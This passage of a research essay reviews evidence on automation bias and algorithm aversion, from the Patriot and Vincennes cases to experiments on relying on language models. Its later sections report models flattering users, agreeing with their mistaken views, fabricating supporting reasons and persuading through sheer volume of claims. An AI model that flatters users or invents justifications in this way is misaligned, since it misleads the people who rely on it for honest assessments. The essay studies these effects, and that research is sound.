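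The crew's orders and training pushed them towards firing. Caplin told Parliament that the battery had misidentified the Tornado while following its self-defence rules of engagement. The Defense Science Board explained that Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft in the campaign, but that batteries could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, and the computer had reported the Tornado as one. Before the Tornado appeared on their screen, the Army's training had also largely determined how far the crew would trust the computer.

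Automation bias explains even less of the F-18 case, where the automatic mode turned an officer's order to get ready into permission to launch. The officer believed the false missile track, but getting ready for a possible missile would have been reasonable even if he had doubted the track.

On the public evidence, doctrine, training and default settings seem to explain more of the two shootdowns than individuals trusting the machine too much. This conclusion is tentative because the Defense Science Board's full report is classified and, according to its public summary, there was often too little data to establish exact causes.

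A simulator experiment could help separate the explanations. Crews would see the Tornado's radar track and have the same minute to decide. Some would also see the computer's classification, and within each group some would have orders to engage early and others to hold fire unless certain. If crews fired much more often when they saw the classification, whatever their orders, the classification would be influencing their judgement. If only their orders changed how often they fired, doctrine would be the better explanation.

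Even if the classification strongly affected crews' decisions, that would not prove bias, since the classification might deserve that weight. The researchers would also need to tell crews how reliable it was and how many friendly aircraft were nearby, then compare their decisions with the best ones available. To test whether crews defer to machines in particular, another group could receive the same classification from a human observer with the same record of accuracy. Recording what crews looked at before firing would show whether they had tried to check the classification.

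The right remedy depends on the cause. The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more involvement and control, with changes to software, displays and training. But more control helps only if operators have an independent way to check the computer. The board found that air-defence systems could not reliably share and match their radar tracks, and that some batteries had only a weak connection even to their own battalion headquarters.

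## Algorithm aversion: rejecting advice that is right

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice that is at least as good as the alternative. It can look like ordinary caution. When the Air Force withdrew the Patriot batteries' authority to engage, for example, its doubt may well have been warranted, given how many friendly aircraft were in the sky. Doubt counts as aversion only when following the advice would have had the better expected outcome.

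People also reject good advice for reasons unrelated to machines. Some give too little weight to anyone's advice, and some are sure of their first answer. Most data cannot separate these two causes, because both keep the final answer close to the first. According to *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019), people typically move only 30 to 35 per cent of the way towards another person's advice, when moving halfway would usually make them more accurate. So moving 30 per cent of the way towards a machine's advice is evidence of algorithm aversion only if the same people would have moved further towards a human adviser's.

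### Seeing the algorithm err

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) ran five studies of how people react to seeing a forecasting model make mistakes. In the first, 361 people acted as admissions officers. They read the applications of real business students and predicted how successful each had been, as a percentile of the class. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same information. Before the paid round, one group made 15 predictions and saw how far off they were, another saw the model's results, a third saw both, and a fourth saw neither. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for their own predictions or the model's on ten more students, at a dollar for each prediction within five percentiles of the truth.

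On average, participants would have earned $1.78 by choosing the model's predictions and $1.38 by choosing their own. Yet those who had seen the model's results chose it less often than those who had not, even if they had seen it outperform them. Participants were more forgiving of themselves than of the model. On a five-point scale, average confidence in the model was 3.04 among people who had seen no results and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's. Average confidence in their own predictions was 2.70 in the first group and 2.47 among those who had seen only their own results, a difference that could be due to chance.

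The result held when participants chose between the model's predictions and a stranger's, so wounded pride can't fully explain it. It also held when participants ranked American states by number of departing air passengers, a task on which people's errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. Among participants who had seen the model do better, the drop in choosing it was statistically significant in only one of the two airline studies, a repeat with 1,036 people.

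Some loss of confidence was reasonable. In the larger airline study, people who had seen no results expected the model to place 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it placed only six. Those who had seen both sets of results expected 16, which was closer but still too many. They were worse at judging the model's average error, which they put at 6.5 ranks when it was 4.4, though their estimate of their own, 8.3, was almost exactly right. People who had seen no results guessed 5.1 for the model, so seeing it perform had made people's estimates of its average error less accurate. However, the researchers asked these questions after the choice, and some participants may have been justifying their decision.

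### The same advice under two labels

Logg and colleagues found that participants gave more weight to the same advice when it was labeled as coming from an algorithm rather than from other people. In one experiment, participants guessed a man's weight from a photograph and then saw an estimate of 163 pounds, one pound below his actual weight. The estimate was the average of many people's guesses, so the researchers could truthfully use either label. They also used averages as the advice when participants forecast songs' chart positions and how attractive one stranger would find another.

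| Task | Weight on advice, human label | Weight on advice, algorithm label |
|---|---|---|
| A man's weight | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Chart position of songs | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Romantic attraction | 0.26 | 0.38 |

Logg and colleagues call this algorithm appreciation. When they asked 119 researchers to predict the romantic-attraction result, the researchers on average expected the opposite.

People can give an algorithm's advice more weight than a person's and still underuse it more. In a further experiment, 671 people learned that the human advice came from one randomly chosen person, while the algorithm drew on the estimates of 314 people. They gave the person's advice a weight of 0.24, when about 0.5 would have been best, and the algorithm's advice a weight of 0.34, when they should have adopted its answer almost entirely.

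Another of the experiments helps to separate doubts about a machine from confidence in oneself. It used the airline task from Dietvorst and colleagues, but participants saw no results before choosing. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88 per cent of people staked their bonus on the algorithm, compared with 66 per cent when the alternative was their own. Confidence in the algorithm was about the same in both groups, but people trusted themselves more than a stranger, so most of the 22-point gap seems to come from self-confidence. Dietvorst and colleagues saw something similar when they paid people for coming within 20 percentiles of the truth instead of five. The easier target raised participants' confidence in their own forecasts but did not change their confidence in the model, and fewer of them chose the model.

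Logg and colleagues also compared 70 national security professionals, most of them working for the American government, with 301 members of the public. One question was whether Britain would start the formal process of leaving the European Union by a certain date. The public gave more weight to advice when it was labelled as an algorithm's. The professionals gave little weight to any advice, and their forecasts were less accurate than the public's when the advice had the algorithm label. Because they discounted human forecasters too, the result shows either a general reluctance to take advice or confidence in their own judgement, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between the two. People often have this kind of finding in mind when they say that experts resist algorithms. The accuracy result rests on only three forecasts, and the advice for one of them was badly wrong.

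### What turns people for or against a machine

The two sets of experiments conflict less than their titles suggest. Participants in the Logg experiments never found out whether the algorithm had been right. In the Dietvorst studies, as Logg and colleagues point out, people who had seen no results either preferred the model or had no clear preference. Aversion appeared once people saw the model make errors. If this carries over to military work, an operator who sees a system's false alarms on every shift would be more prone to aversion than an analyst who uses a model to forecast another government's behaviour and must wait years to learn whether it was right.

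Whether people use an algorithm's advice also depends on how the choice is set up. Dietvorst's admissions officers had to hand over all ten predictions to the algorithm or none, whereas Logg's participants could move part of the way toward the advice. In three later studies, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, 2016) found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly.

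People's reactions to algorithms also depend on whether the task is objective or subjective, according to earlier research summarised in *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth* (2026). That research also found that people resist medical AI because they think it overlooks what is unique about them. The romantic-attraction result seems to contradict these findings, but those participants were predicting a stranger's taste, whereas people choosing books, films or jokes for themselves have preferred their friends' recommendations to a computer's.

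*AI aversion or appreciation*, a 2025 meta-analysis, proposes one rule to explain these findings. People prefer AI when they think it is more capable than humans and that the decision doesn't need tailoring to an individual. Otherwise, they prefer a human. The analysis pooled more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants, according to MIT Sloan, and the results matched the rule. Identifying an aircraft needs no such tailoring, so under this rule people's preference would depend on how capable they think the AI is, and a visible error makes it seem less capable. One weakness is that coders, rather than the participants whose preferences the rule is meant to explain, rated how capable AI seemed in each setting.

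Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) pooled 440 results from 76,142 people and found a small average aversion, about a fifth of a standard deviation. They argue that it varies strongly with context, is changing quickly and is often an artefact of how researchers study it. Their subjects were consumers, and a consumer who says she prefers a human adviser might still follow a machine's advice.

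There is less evidence on how stakes affect algorithm aversion. Participants in the experiments above played for small bonuses and raffle prizes. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) cites earlier work suggesting that ethical concerns increase aversion when automated advice affects high-risk decisions.

### Why one person can make both errors

The same person can show both automation bias and algorithm aversion, because the first error happens when advice is wrong and the second when it is right. Good judgement is therefore not a midpoint between them. Adams, the invented officer who classified 100 aircraft, followed wrong advice seven times and rejected right advice five times in the same session. Someone who accepts all the machine's advice cannot reject good advice, but someone who accepts only some of it can make both errors.

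The best direct evidence comes from *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), which counted how often people followed wrong AI advice and how often they rejected right advice in an aircraft-identification task. West Point cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as civilians of similar age and education, but the two groups rejected right advice about equally often. If both errors depended only on overall trust in the AI, the cadets should also have rejected more right advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that participants who stick with their first answer may distrust the AI or may just feel sure, so the count of aversion probably includes some self-confidence.

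A remedy for one error can still make the other worse. Suppose a trainer, worried about Adams's seven commission errors, persuades her to switch to the system's answer half as often, and she cuts back equally on good and bad advice. She will follow wrong advice only three or four times but reject right advice 12 or 13 times, and her score will fall from 78 to about 74. Persuading her to trust the system more would have the opposite effect. Teaching her to recognise the cluttered pictures on which the system fails would avoid this trade-off.

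### Did the crew of the Vincennes reject good advice?

Kahn and colleagues give the destruction of Iran Air Flight 655 as an example of algorithm aversion. They write that the cruiser's Aegis system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected this output. The event is a clear case of aversion only if the system gave the crew the right answer and they noticed it and set it aside.

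Aegis did not provide such an answer. Admiral Crowe, Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement of the investigation, published by the US Department of Defense, that the Navy had never advertised Aegis as able to identify the type of aircraft it tracked, which was "still a matter for human judgment". The system collected accurate sensor data, and the crew had to interpret it.

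Some of that data, such as the climb and the civilian identification code, pointed to an airliner. But at least one reading on an operator's console also showed a second identification signal, Mode II, with a code that American intelligence had linked to Iranian F-14 fighters, and the operator announced an F-14. Flight 655 was not transmitting in Mode II. The operator had aimed the equipment at the airfield the airliner had just left, and the setting did not follow the aircraft automatically, so he may have picked up a different plane. If so, his mistake was closer to a commission error than to aversion, because he acted on a machine's reading without checking which aircraft it came from.

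The correct advice that the crew passed over came from a person. One officer suggested that the contact might be a commercial aircraft, and nobody else in the ship's combat information centre took up the idea.

The altitude reports are harder to explain. The captain received correct figures until the aircraft was about 15 nautical miles away. Then the officer in charge of tactical information began reporting that it was descending, and 20 to 30 seconds later the captain decided to fire. The airliner was above 13,000 feet and still climbing. Three others on watch supported the false report, though perhaps not independently, and the investigators could not reconcile it with the recorded data. The officer would have shown something like aversion if he had read "climbing" and chosen to disbelieve it, but the endorsement contains no sign that he did. The captain could not have rejected the correct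 figure, because his crew was giving him a false one.

The crew had many reasons to expect an attack. They were in a gunfight with Iranian boats, Iran had recently moved F-14s to the aircraft's departure airfield, and intelligence had warned of an unusual assault around the Fourth of July weekend. The aircraft took off 27 minutes later than any scheduled airline departure, flew straight towards the ship and did not answer the crew's warnings. People who expect a fighter may misread a display or misremember a number, and the lead investigator suspected this kind of distortion.

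Expectation explains this record better than aversion does, though perhaps not completely. Cox describes a reassigned track number, which could have led someone to read accurate figures for the wrong aircraft without distorting them. Crowe was also defending the captain, and he doubted that the altitude error had changed the decision.

The crew does not seem to have distrusted Aegis in general, since they based their F-14 identification on one of its readings, so training them to trust it more would have been a poor remedy. Crowe recommended changing the displays so that the large screen would show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending and officers would no longer have to look back and forth between screens for vital data.

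## Accepting a language model's answer without checking it

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, answers in paragraphs, whereas a Patriot display shows a label and a forecasting model produces a number. It gives reasons, responds to follow-up questions and keeps the same assured tone on almost any subject. An officer can ask it about bridge loads, river currents and an enemy general's habits in one sitting, and the wording may not show which answer is weakest.

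Armed forces already use language models for planning. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) lists several American programmes. Defense Llama is a version of Meta's model that Scale AI adapted to draft courses of action and analyse adversaries, and Thunderforge is a pilot for war-gaming and planning across a theatre. Defense One (2026) reported that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, worried that people not trained to evaluate its tools' output might use them.

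A language model can produce reasons to fit a conclusion it has already been given. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) cites research by Turpin and colleagues in which models fabricated justifications for conclusions that users had supplied. Written reasons ought to help because a reader can check them, but a reader who finds them plausible may have checked less than she thinks.

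A staff officer whose commander favours crossing a river at night might ask a language model to assess the plan and get two fluent pages supporting it. No published experiment has put officers in exactly this situation, but several recent ones are relevant to what the officer might do next.

### Following a chatbot that is secretly wrong

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,372 people and 9,593 trials. Participants answered seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the answer that first comes to mind is wrong. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

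Most participants could consult a chatbot, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, next to each puzzle. Hidden instructions made it give, at random, either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. Participants did not have to open the chat or follow its advice.

| Correct answers (per cent) | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 45.8 | 71.0 | 31.5 |
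| Study 2, no time limit | 46.9 | 80.0 | 20.4 |
| Study 2, 30 seconds per puzzle | 32.6 | 71.3 | 12.1 |
| Study 3, no payment or feedback | 42.4 | 68.5 | 30.7 |
| Study 3, payment and feedback | 64.2 | 81.0 | 45.5 |

The chatbot columns for Study 2 cover only people who opened the chat at least twice. The other rows cover everyone, including people who never opened it.

In Study 1, with 359 people in a laboratory, access to the chatbot raised accuracy by 25 points when the chatbot was right and lowered it by about 14 when the chatbot was wrong (the abstract gives 15). People opened the chat on just over half of the puzzles. They adopted its wrong answers about 80 per cent of the time.

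That 80 per cent overstates the harm, because many of these people would have got the puzzle wrong anyway. Assuming access to the chatbot didn't affect accuracy when people left the chat closed, the whole 14-point drop came from the 53 per cent of puzzles on which they opened it, and accuracy on those puzzles fell by about 27 points. So in roughly a third of the cases where people adopted a wrong answer, they would have answered correctly without the chatbot. In most of the other cases, the chatbot supplied or confirmed a mistake they would have made alone.

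Average confidence was 65 per cent without the chatbot and 77 per cent with it, and did not fall reliably as people received more wrong answers. Average accuracy rose only from 46 to about 51 per cent, so the gap between confidence and accuracy widened from about 20 points to 26. If Clarke reacts the same way, she will brief her commander more confidently than her knowledge of the plan justifies, and he may take her confidence as a sign that she has checked the plan.

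In Study 2, about half of the 485 participants had a limit of 30 seconds per puzzle. They opened the chat slightly less often than the others and adopted its wrong answers about as often (72 per cent of the time, against 75 for the others). The time limit did little to lower the accuracy of frequent chatbot users when the chatbot was correct, but when it was wrong, their accuracy under the limit fell to 12 per cent. Some of that drop may come from people running out of time, since Shaw and Nave scored unanswered puzzles as wrong.

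In Study 3, some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42 per cent of the chatbot's wrong answers, while the other participants rejected 20 per cent, and they followed its right answers slightly more often than the others did. By contrast, in the airline and admissions studies of Dietvorst and colleagues, seeing a model err made people less willing to use it at all. One likely reason for the difference is that people can check a puzzle themselves, so they could reject the bad answers without giving up the good ones.

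Shaw and Nave conclude that incentives and feedback reduced reliance on wrong answers but did not eliminate it. The figures in the table look less encouraging. Payment and feedback raised accuracy by 15 points when the chatbot was wrong, but by 22 points when people had no chatbot. A wrong chatbot therefore lowered accuracy by about 19 points among people who got payment and feedback, compared with 12 among the others. This comparison is rough because the figures without a chatbot come from one puzzle per person. Because the same group got both payment and feedback, the study cannot show which helped. Clarke has plenty of motivation, but she will get no feedback until the crossing has begun.

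### Is cognitive surrender a new phenomenon?

Shaw and Nave use the term cognitive surrender for adopting an AI's answer as one's own with minimal scrutiny. They argue that this differs from cognitive offloading, in which people hand a specific mental task to a tool but keep control of the overall judgement, as when a planner uses a calculator to add up fuel loads. They also distinguish it from automation bias, which they describe in terms of specific errors, whereas surrender is a broader dependence in which people stop deliberating.

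*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) also uses the first distinction, to explain why students retained less mathematics when they used generative AI, although calculators and search engines had not had that effect. A student using a calculator still has to decide what to calculate, but a chatbot can do the whole problem.

The case for separating surrender from automation bias is weaker. When participants opened the chat and it gave a wrong answer, they adopted that answer 73 per cent of the time across the three studies. Shaw and Nave counted this as surrender, but these are commission errors, like those Skitka's students made in the simulated cockpit. The count also does not show whether anyone stopped thinking. Shaw and Nave did not record first answers, so a participant who had settled on "10 cents" before seeing the chatbot agree would count as having surrendered. They classified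 people who rejected the wrong answer and solved the puzzle as offloading, although those people ended up doing the work themselves.

Shaw and Nave argue that Study 3 helps separate the explanations. If people follow the chatbot only because they think it is accurate, then feedback exposing its errors should make them follow it less. The feedback did have that effect, but people still adopted 58 per cent of the wrong answers they saw. They could have stopped using their own judgement, or a few rounds of feedback could just have been too little to overcome a reasonable belief that chatbots are good at puzzles.

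*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats surrender as an especially consequential form of misplaced reliance, which seems closer to what the experiments measured. The behaviour looks like automation bias, but with a chatbot it can occur on almost any question a person can type, including questions of strategy that no earlier machine answered. To show that surrender is more than automation bias, researchers could give people the same wrong answer, either as a number alone or with a fluent explanation, and record whether they tried to solve the puzzle themselves.

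The size of the effect depends heavily on the design. The puzzles make the wrong answer intuitively attractive, which made the chatbot's errors easier to accept. The chatbot was also wrong about half the time, probably far more often than a current model would be on such puzzles, and nobody told participants its error rate. Hullman and colleagues' objection about missing base rates has less force here than usual, because participants could have caught many of the errors with simple arithmetic. People who trusted AI more followed the wrong answers more often, and people who scored higher on a short intelligence test followed them less often.

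The participants were also members of the public with little at stake. Clarke knows far more about river crossings than they knew about trick puzzles, which should make her harder to mislead. But she cannot check a plan with one line of arithmetic, so the experiments do not show whether she would do better or worse.

### Giving up "I don't know"

An adviser is often most useful when she tells her commander that she does not know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people that measured whether they would decline to answer, which Shaw and Nave did not measure. Participants were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle, and could decline any of them. The researchers chose questions that their language model nearly always got wrong.

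In the first experiment, people without the AI declined to answer 36 per cent of the questions, while people who could consult it declined 6 per cent. In the second experiment, which used stored answers so that the tool always responded, the figures were 44 and 3 per cent.

The other three experiments tested whether money would restore caution. Some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. Under this rule, answering pays only if the chance of being right is above 50 per cent. In the third experiment, payment made no clear difference to how often people declined. In the fourth, the researchers repeated the payment rule at every question:

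| Fourth experiment (per cent of questions) | No AI | AI available |
|---|---|---|
| Declined, no payment | 32 | 2 |
| Declined, payment | 41 | 8 |
| Correct, no payment | 28 | 11 |
| Correct, payment | 27 | 16 |

Payment led people with access to the AI to consult it less often and answer more accurately, but they still declined to answer far less often than people without access. On these averages, a paid participant with the AI would have lost about 36 cents over the six questions, and one without it about 3 cents. The pattern was much the same in the final experiment, which displayed the advice automatically. There, 7 per cent declined when paid and shown the advice, against 39 per cent without AI.

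Only the third experiment measured confidence. Among unpaid participants, it averaged 30 out of 100 without the AI and 76 with it. Payment lowered the average for people with the AI only slightly, to 74.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that participants cannot have been sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because the advice was usually wrong. But the objection of Hullman and colleagues applies here, since participants did not know how unreliable the tool was on these questions. When the researchers tried several leading models, all of them failed the hardest question but often got the others right. No one has tested whether people would stop declining to the same extent with a more accurate AI.

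The experiments show that people stop saying they don't know once a machine offers an answer. Suppose the night crossing depends on whether the enemy has a reserve battalion behind the far bank, and nobody on the staff knows. Without the model, Clarke might list this as a gap and ask for a reconnaissance flight. If the model writes that the enemy has probably committed its reserves elsewhere, she may leave the gap out of her briefing, and the commander will not know that he needs to send the aircraft.

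### Answers that agree with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user, often at the expense of accuracy. It arises partly because developers train models on human ratings, and people tend to rate agreeable answers highly. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, cite tests of seven model families in which a user's wrong opinion led the model to agree with it 64 per cent of the time on average.

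Their own experiment comes closest to Clarke's problem. They asked 557 people to discover a rule governing sets of three numbers, starting with the example 2-4-6. In each of three rounds, participants told a chatbot their guess and how sure they were, and the chatbot showed them another set that obeyed the rule. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but many people guess something narrower, such as even numbers that rise by two.

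When the sets came from a random list, 29.5 per cent of participants found the rule. When OpenAI's GPT-5.1 chose the sets without special instructions, only 5.9 per cent did, similar to the 8.4 per cent who found it when the researchers told the model to confirm people's guesses. Participants who used GPT-5.1 without special instructions also became more confident. People in the random-list group were more likely to drop out before the end, so the difference in discovery rates may be somewhat overstated.

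Even someone who reasons perfectly can become nearly certain of something false if they do not know how a chatbot chose its examples. Suppose a participant thinks "even numbers rising by two" and "any even numbers" are equally likely, and then sees 8-10-12. If the set were a random example, the odds would move to 10 to 1 in favour of the narrower rule, because every set under that rule rises by two but perhaps only one in ten does under the broader rule. A second such set would move the odds to 100 to 1. But a chatbot that picks sets to match the participant's guess would show 8-10-12 under either rule, so the odds should not move.

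The same problem arises if Clarke tells the model which plan the commander prefers. The model may return six true points in favour of a night crossing, which would look like strong evidence. But if it selected them because they support the plan, it could probably have found six for a bad plan too. She would learn more by asking about two or three plans without revealing the favourite. Asking only for objections may not be enough, since participants whose chatbot chose sets to contradict their guesses found the rule 14 per cent of the time.

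A chatbot's agreement can also change what people intend to do. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than humans did. In an experiment reported in an earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 people discussed a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot. Those whose chatbot tended to agree with them became surer they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, but they rated its answers as better and trusted it more.

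The agreeable chatbot was also less likely to mention the other person's point of view. In a military plan the other person is the enemy, and an assessment that neglects how the enemy might respond omits much of what the commander needs to know. A quarrel between friends is only loosely comparable to a military plan, but the finding gives Clarke a reason to check whether the two pages cover the enemy's possible responses.

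The evidence that sycophancy inflates confidence is mixed. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reported this effect in experiments on political topics with 3,285 people. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people became more confident after discussing everyday questions with a chatbot, but the average increase did not differ significantly between agreeable and objective versions. Discussing a question may raise confidence by itself.

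The legal scholar Jonathan Kwik has applied this worry to targeting. In his example, which the Asser Institute's *Digital yes-men* summarises, a system tells an officer that a target is clear of civilians, although a family has just moved in to shelter from bombing. An officer hoping to strike would have little reason to question that answer.

### Persuasion by volume

A model can also change the minds of people who start out opposed. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in four experiments covering 18,978 text conversations. In most of them, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it for about 14 minutes and rated it again.

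The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for cash prizes. The debaters moved people's ratings 8.3 points more than a chat about something else did, and AI moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Professional fundraisers did slightly worse than the debaters. AI also persuaded people to give about three times as much of a £1 bonus to charity as the fundraisers did.

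AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it gives. It averaged 294 words per reply, compared with 54 for the debaters. When the researchers limited AI to about the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Across the groups, the number of factual claims per conversation predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. This correlation rests on only 13 group averages and does not prove that extra claims caused the difference. Participants also seemed largely unable to tell when claims were false, since the number of inaccurate claims a persuader made had almost no relation to whether they felt they had been lied to.

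These models had instructions to persuade, and the participants were members of the public discussing policy, so the effect on an officer reading a requested assessment could be much smaller. AI's advantage was also somewhat smaller among people who knew more about an issue. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the shift due to AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. That decline would do little to protect Clarke's commander, who may order the crossing the same night.

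If Clarke had doubts about the plan, a two-page answer with forty claims could weaken them even if none of the claims addressed her reason for doubting. She would have time to check perhaps five. A half-page answer limited to the assumptions the crossing depends on would be easier to check and might be less persuasive, although in the experiments AI with short, slow replies was still as persuasive as the coached debaters.

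## What time pressure, stress and high stakes do to the use of advice

Clarke had time to check perhaps five of the model's forty claims. The Patriot crew in Iraq had about a minute and had reason to think a missile was heading toward them. The crew faced time pressure, stress and high stakes at once, but these can occur separately. A president may have a week to make a decision on which thousands of lives depend, and a quiz contestant may be rushed without being afraid.

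A short deadline leaves people no time to check advice. Stress is the reaction of body and mind to a situation that demands more than a person can handle, and it may weaken the ability to check advice. High stakes give people a reason to check, so they should make checking more likely.

### Time pressure

If people anchor on advice they see first, a deadline would leave them less time to move away from it. People who have already reached their own answer could instead use the advice less under a deadline, because they may not have time to reconsider.

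Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, gave participants logic puzzles and showed some of them an AI's advice with each puzzle and others only after they had answered. Participants chose a medicine for a sick alien by applying a list of rules to its symptoms. The best medicine scored 1 point, one that worked but was not the best scored half a point, and a wrong one scored nothing. The AI recommended the best medicine 60 per cent of the time and split the rest evenly between workable and wrong ones, so someone who always followed it would have averaged 0.70 points per puzzle.

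In the main experiment, 316 people worked on puzzles for 20 minutes. About half saw a clock with a recommended time of 60 seconds per puzzle. The clock turned red when the 60 seconds ran out, but they could still answer.

| | No AI | Advice shown first | Own answer first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score, no clock | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Average score, clock | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Seconds per puzzle, no clock | 86 | 76 | 79 |
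| Seconds per puzzle, clock | 44 | 41 | 55 |
| Poor advice followed, no clock | – | 41% | 36% |
| Poor advice followed, clock | – | 59% | 44% |

"Poor advice" here means any recommendation other than the best medicine. When people saw the advice before answering, time pressure raised the share of poor advice they followed by 18 percentage points. The standard errors imply that the true rise could plausibly be from about 7 to 29 points. The smaller rise among people who answered before seeing the advice could be due to chance.

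Swaroop and colleagues call following poor advice over-reliance, but some of the increase under time pressure may have been sensible. Time pressure lowered accuracy by 15 points for people without AI and by only 3 for people with it, so the advice helped more when people were in a hurry. Half of the poor recommendations were also for medicines that would work. A hurried participant who confirmed that a medicine would work and moved on was doing roughly what Klein's fire commanders did when they took the first workable option.

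An earlier experiment with 159 people found a weaker effect. Each participant completed four five-minute blocks, alternating between working with and without the clock. The rate of following poor advice rose only from 51 per cent without the clock to 56 per cent with it, a difference that could be due to chance. People who had worked against the clock kept working quickly after it was removed, which made the two conditions harder to compare. If soldiers do the same, drills that reward speed could lead crews to rush decisions even when they have plenty of time.

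Some people followed poor advice much more than others, and those who did so in the first half of a session tended to do so in the second. The researchers therefore divided participants into two equal groups, over-reliers and the rest. Only the rest scored higher than both the AI alone and people working without it. This result partly follows from how the groups were defined, since following poor advice lowers a person's score, but a similar pattern appeared when the researchers grouped people by their behavior in the first half and compared their scores in the second. None of the personality measures reliably predicted who would over-rely.

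For over-reliers working on hard puzzles under time pressure, having to answer before seeing the advice raised the average score from 0.55 to 0.70. The others scored about the same either way and were faster when the advice came first. This analysis was exploratory and used only a small part of the sample, but it suggests that making everyone answer first would waste the time of people who already use advice well. In the main comparison, answering first added 14 seconds per puzzle, a large part of a one-minute engagement.

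Experts also seem to rely more on advice when they are rushed. Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024), in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, asked 28 pathology specialists, most with at least 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of cells in an image that were tumour cells. They judged 20 images alone and, two weeks later, the same images with an AI's estimate. For half of the images, they had a ten-second countdown, and the image blurred shortly before time ran out.

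The researchers measured reliance with a variant of the weight on advice. The average rose from 0.49 without the countdown to 0.55 with it, which is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.005 on a test for a rise only). *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), which appears to reanalyse data from the same specialists, reports a rise from 0.48 to 0.54 (p = 0.017 on a test for a change in either direction).

The effect is small in practice. If a pathologist's first estimate was 40 per cent and the AI's estimate was 60, these averages imply a final answer of about 50 per cent without the countdown and 51 with it. Unlike the usual weight on advice, this measure also counts movement away from the advice as reliance. If people's estimates are more erratic when they hurry, the figure could rise even if nobody relies more on the AI.

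In a study by Rosbach and colleagues, a countdown seemed to weaken specialists' tendency to favour advice that matched their own mistaken views. The researchers had expected it to strengthen that tendency. They suggest that people in a hurry may accept advice whether or not it fits what they already think.

Other results are less consistent. In *Under Pressure*, a master's thesis, van Rossum (2025) had 74 people judge patterns resembling QR codes with advice from an AI that was right 60 or 80 per cent of the time. With enough time, participants were biased against the less accurate AI's advice. Time pressure reduced this bias but did not make them rely more on the more accurate AI. In Shaw and Nave's experiment, a 30-second limit barely changed how often people adopted a chatbot's wrong answers.

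The effect of time pressure may also depend on which part of the decision people have to rush. *From 911 to Hospital* (2026), a paper on emergency medical services, says earlier research found that people rely more on AI suggestions when they have had little time to look at the case first. Swaroop and colleagues describe a more mixed result from an experiment by Cao and colleagues, in which everyone answered before seeing the advice. Shortening the time before that first answer did not consistently increase reliance, and shortening the time to reconsider usually reduced it. A deadline may therefore favour whichever answer a person has in mind first, which at a console is often the machine's.

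### Stress

Stress could make people more or less likely to follow a machine's advice. It tends to impair working memory, flexible thinking and planning, which people need to compare a recommendation with other evidence, so they may accept the recommendation unchecked. But stress also makes people more fearful and alert to danger, which may make them distrust a system they do not know well.

Most stress experiments do not involve an adviser. *Acute stress impairs decision-making at varying levels of decision complexity* (Doroc, Yadav and Murawski, 2025) reports a University of Melbourne study that tested 42 people, mostly students, on two days. On one day they took the Trier Social Stress Test, a mock job interview that makes people feel judged (Frisch, Häusser and Mojzisch, 2015, *The Trier Social Stress Test as a paradigm*). They gave a speech and then counted down from 2047 in steps of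 17 while two supposed experts watched. On the other day they did an easier version with no audience.

After each session, participants had up to 40 seconds for each of 72 puzzles. Each puzzle showed eight items with weights and values, and participants had to say whether any combination was light enough to carry and valuable enough to reach a target. The puzzles were harder when the target was close to the highest value possible within the weight limit. Participants in the main analysis got about 90 per cent of the easy puzzles right and 69 per cent of the hard ones.

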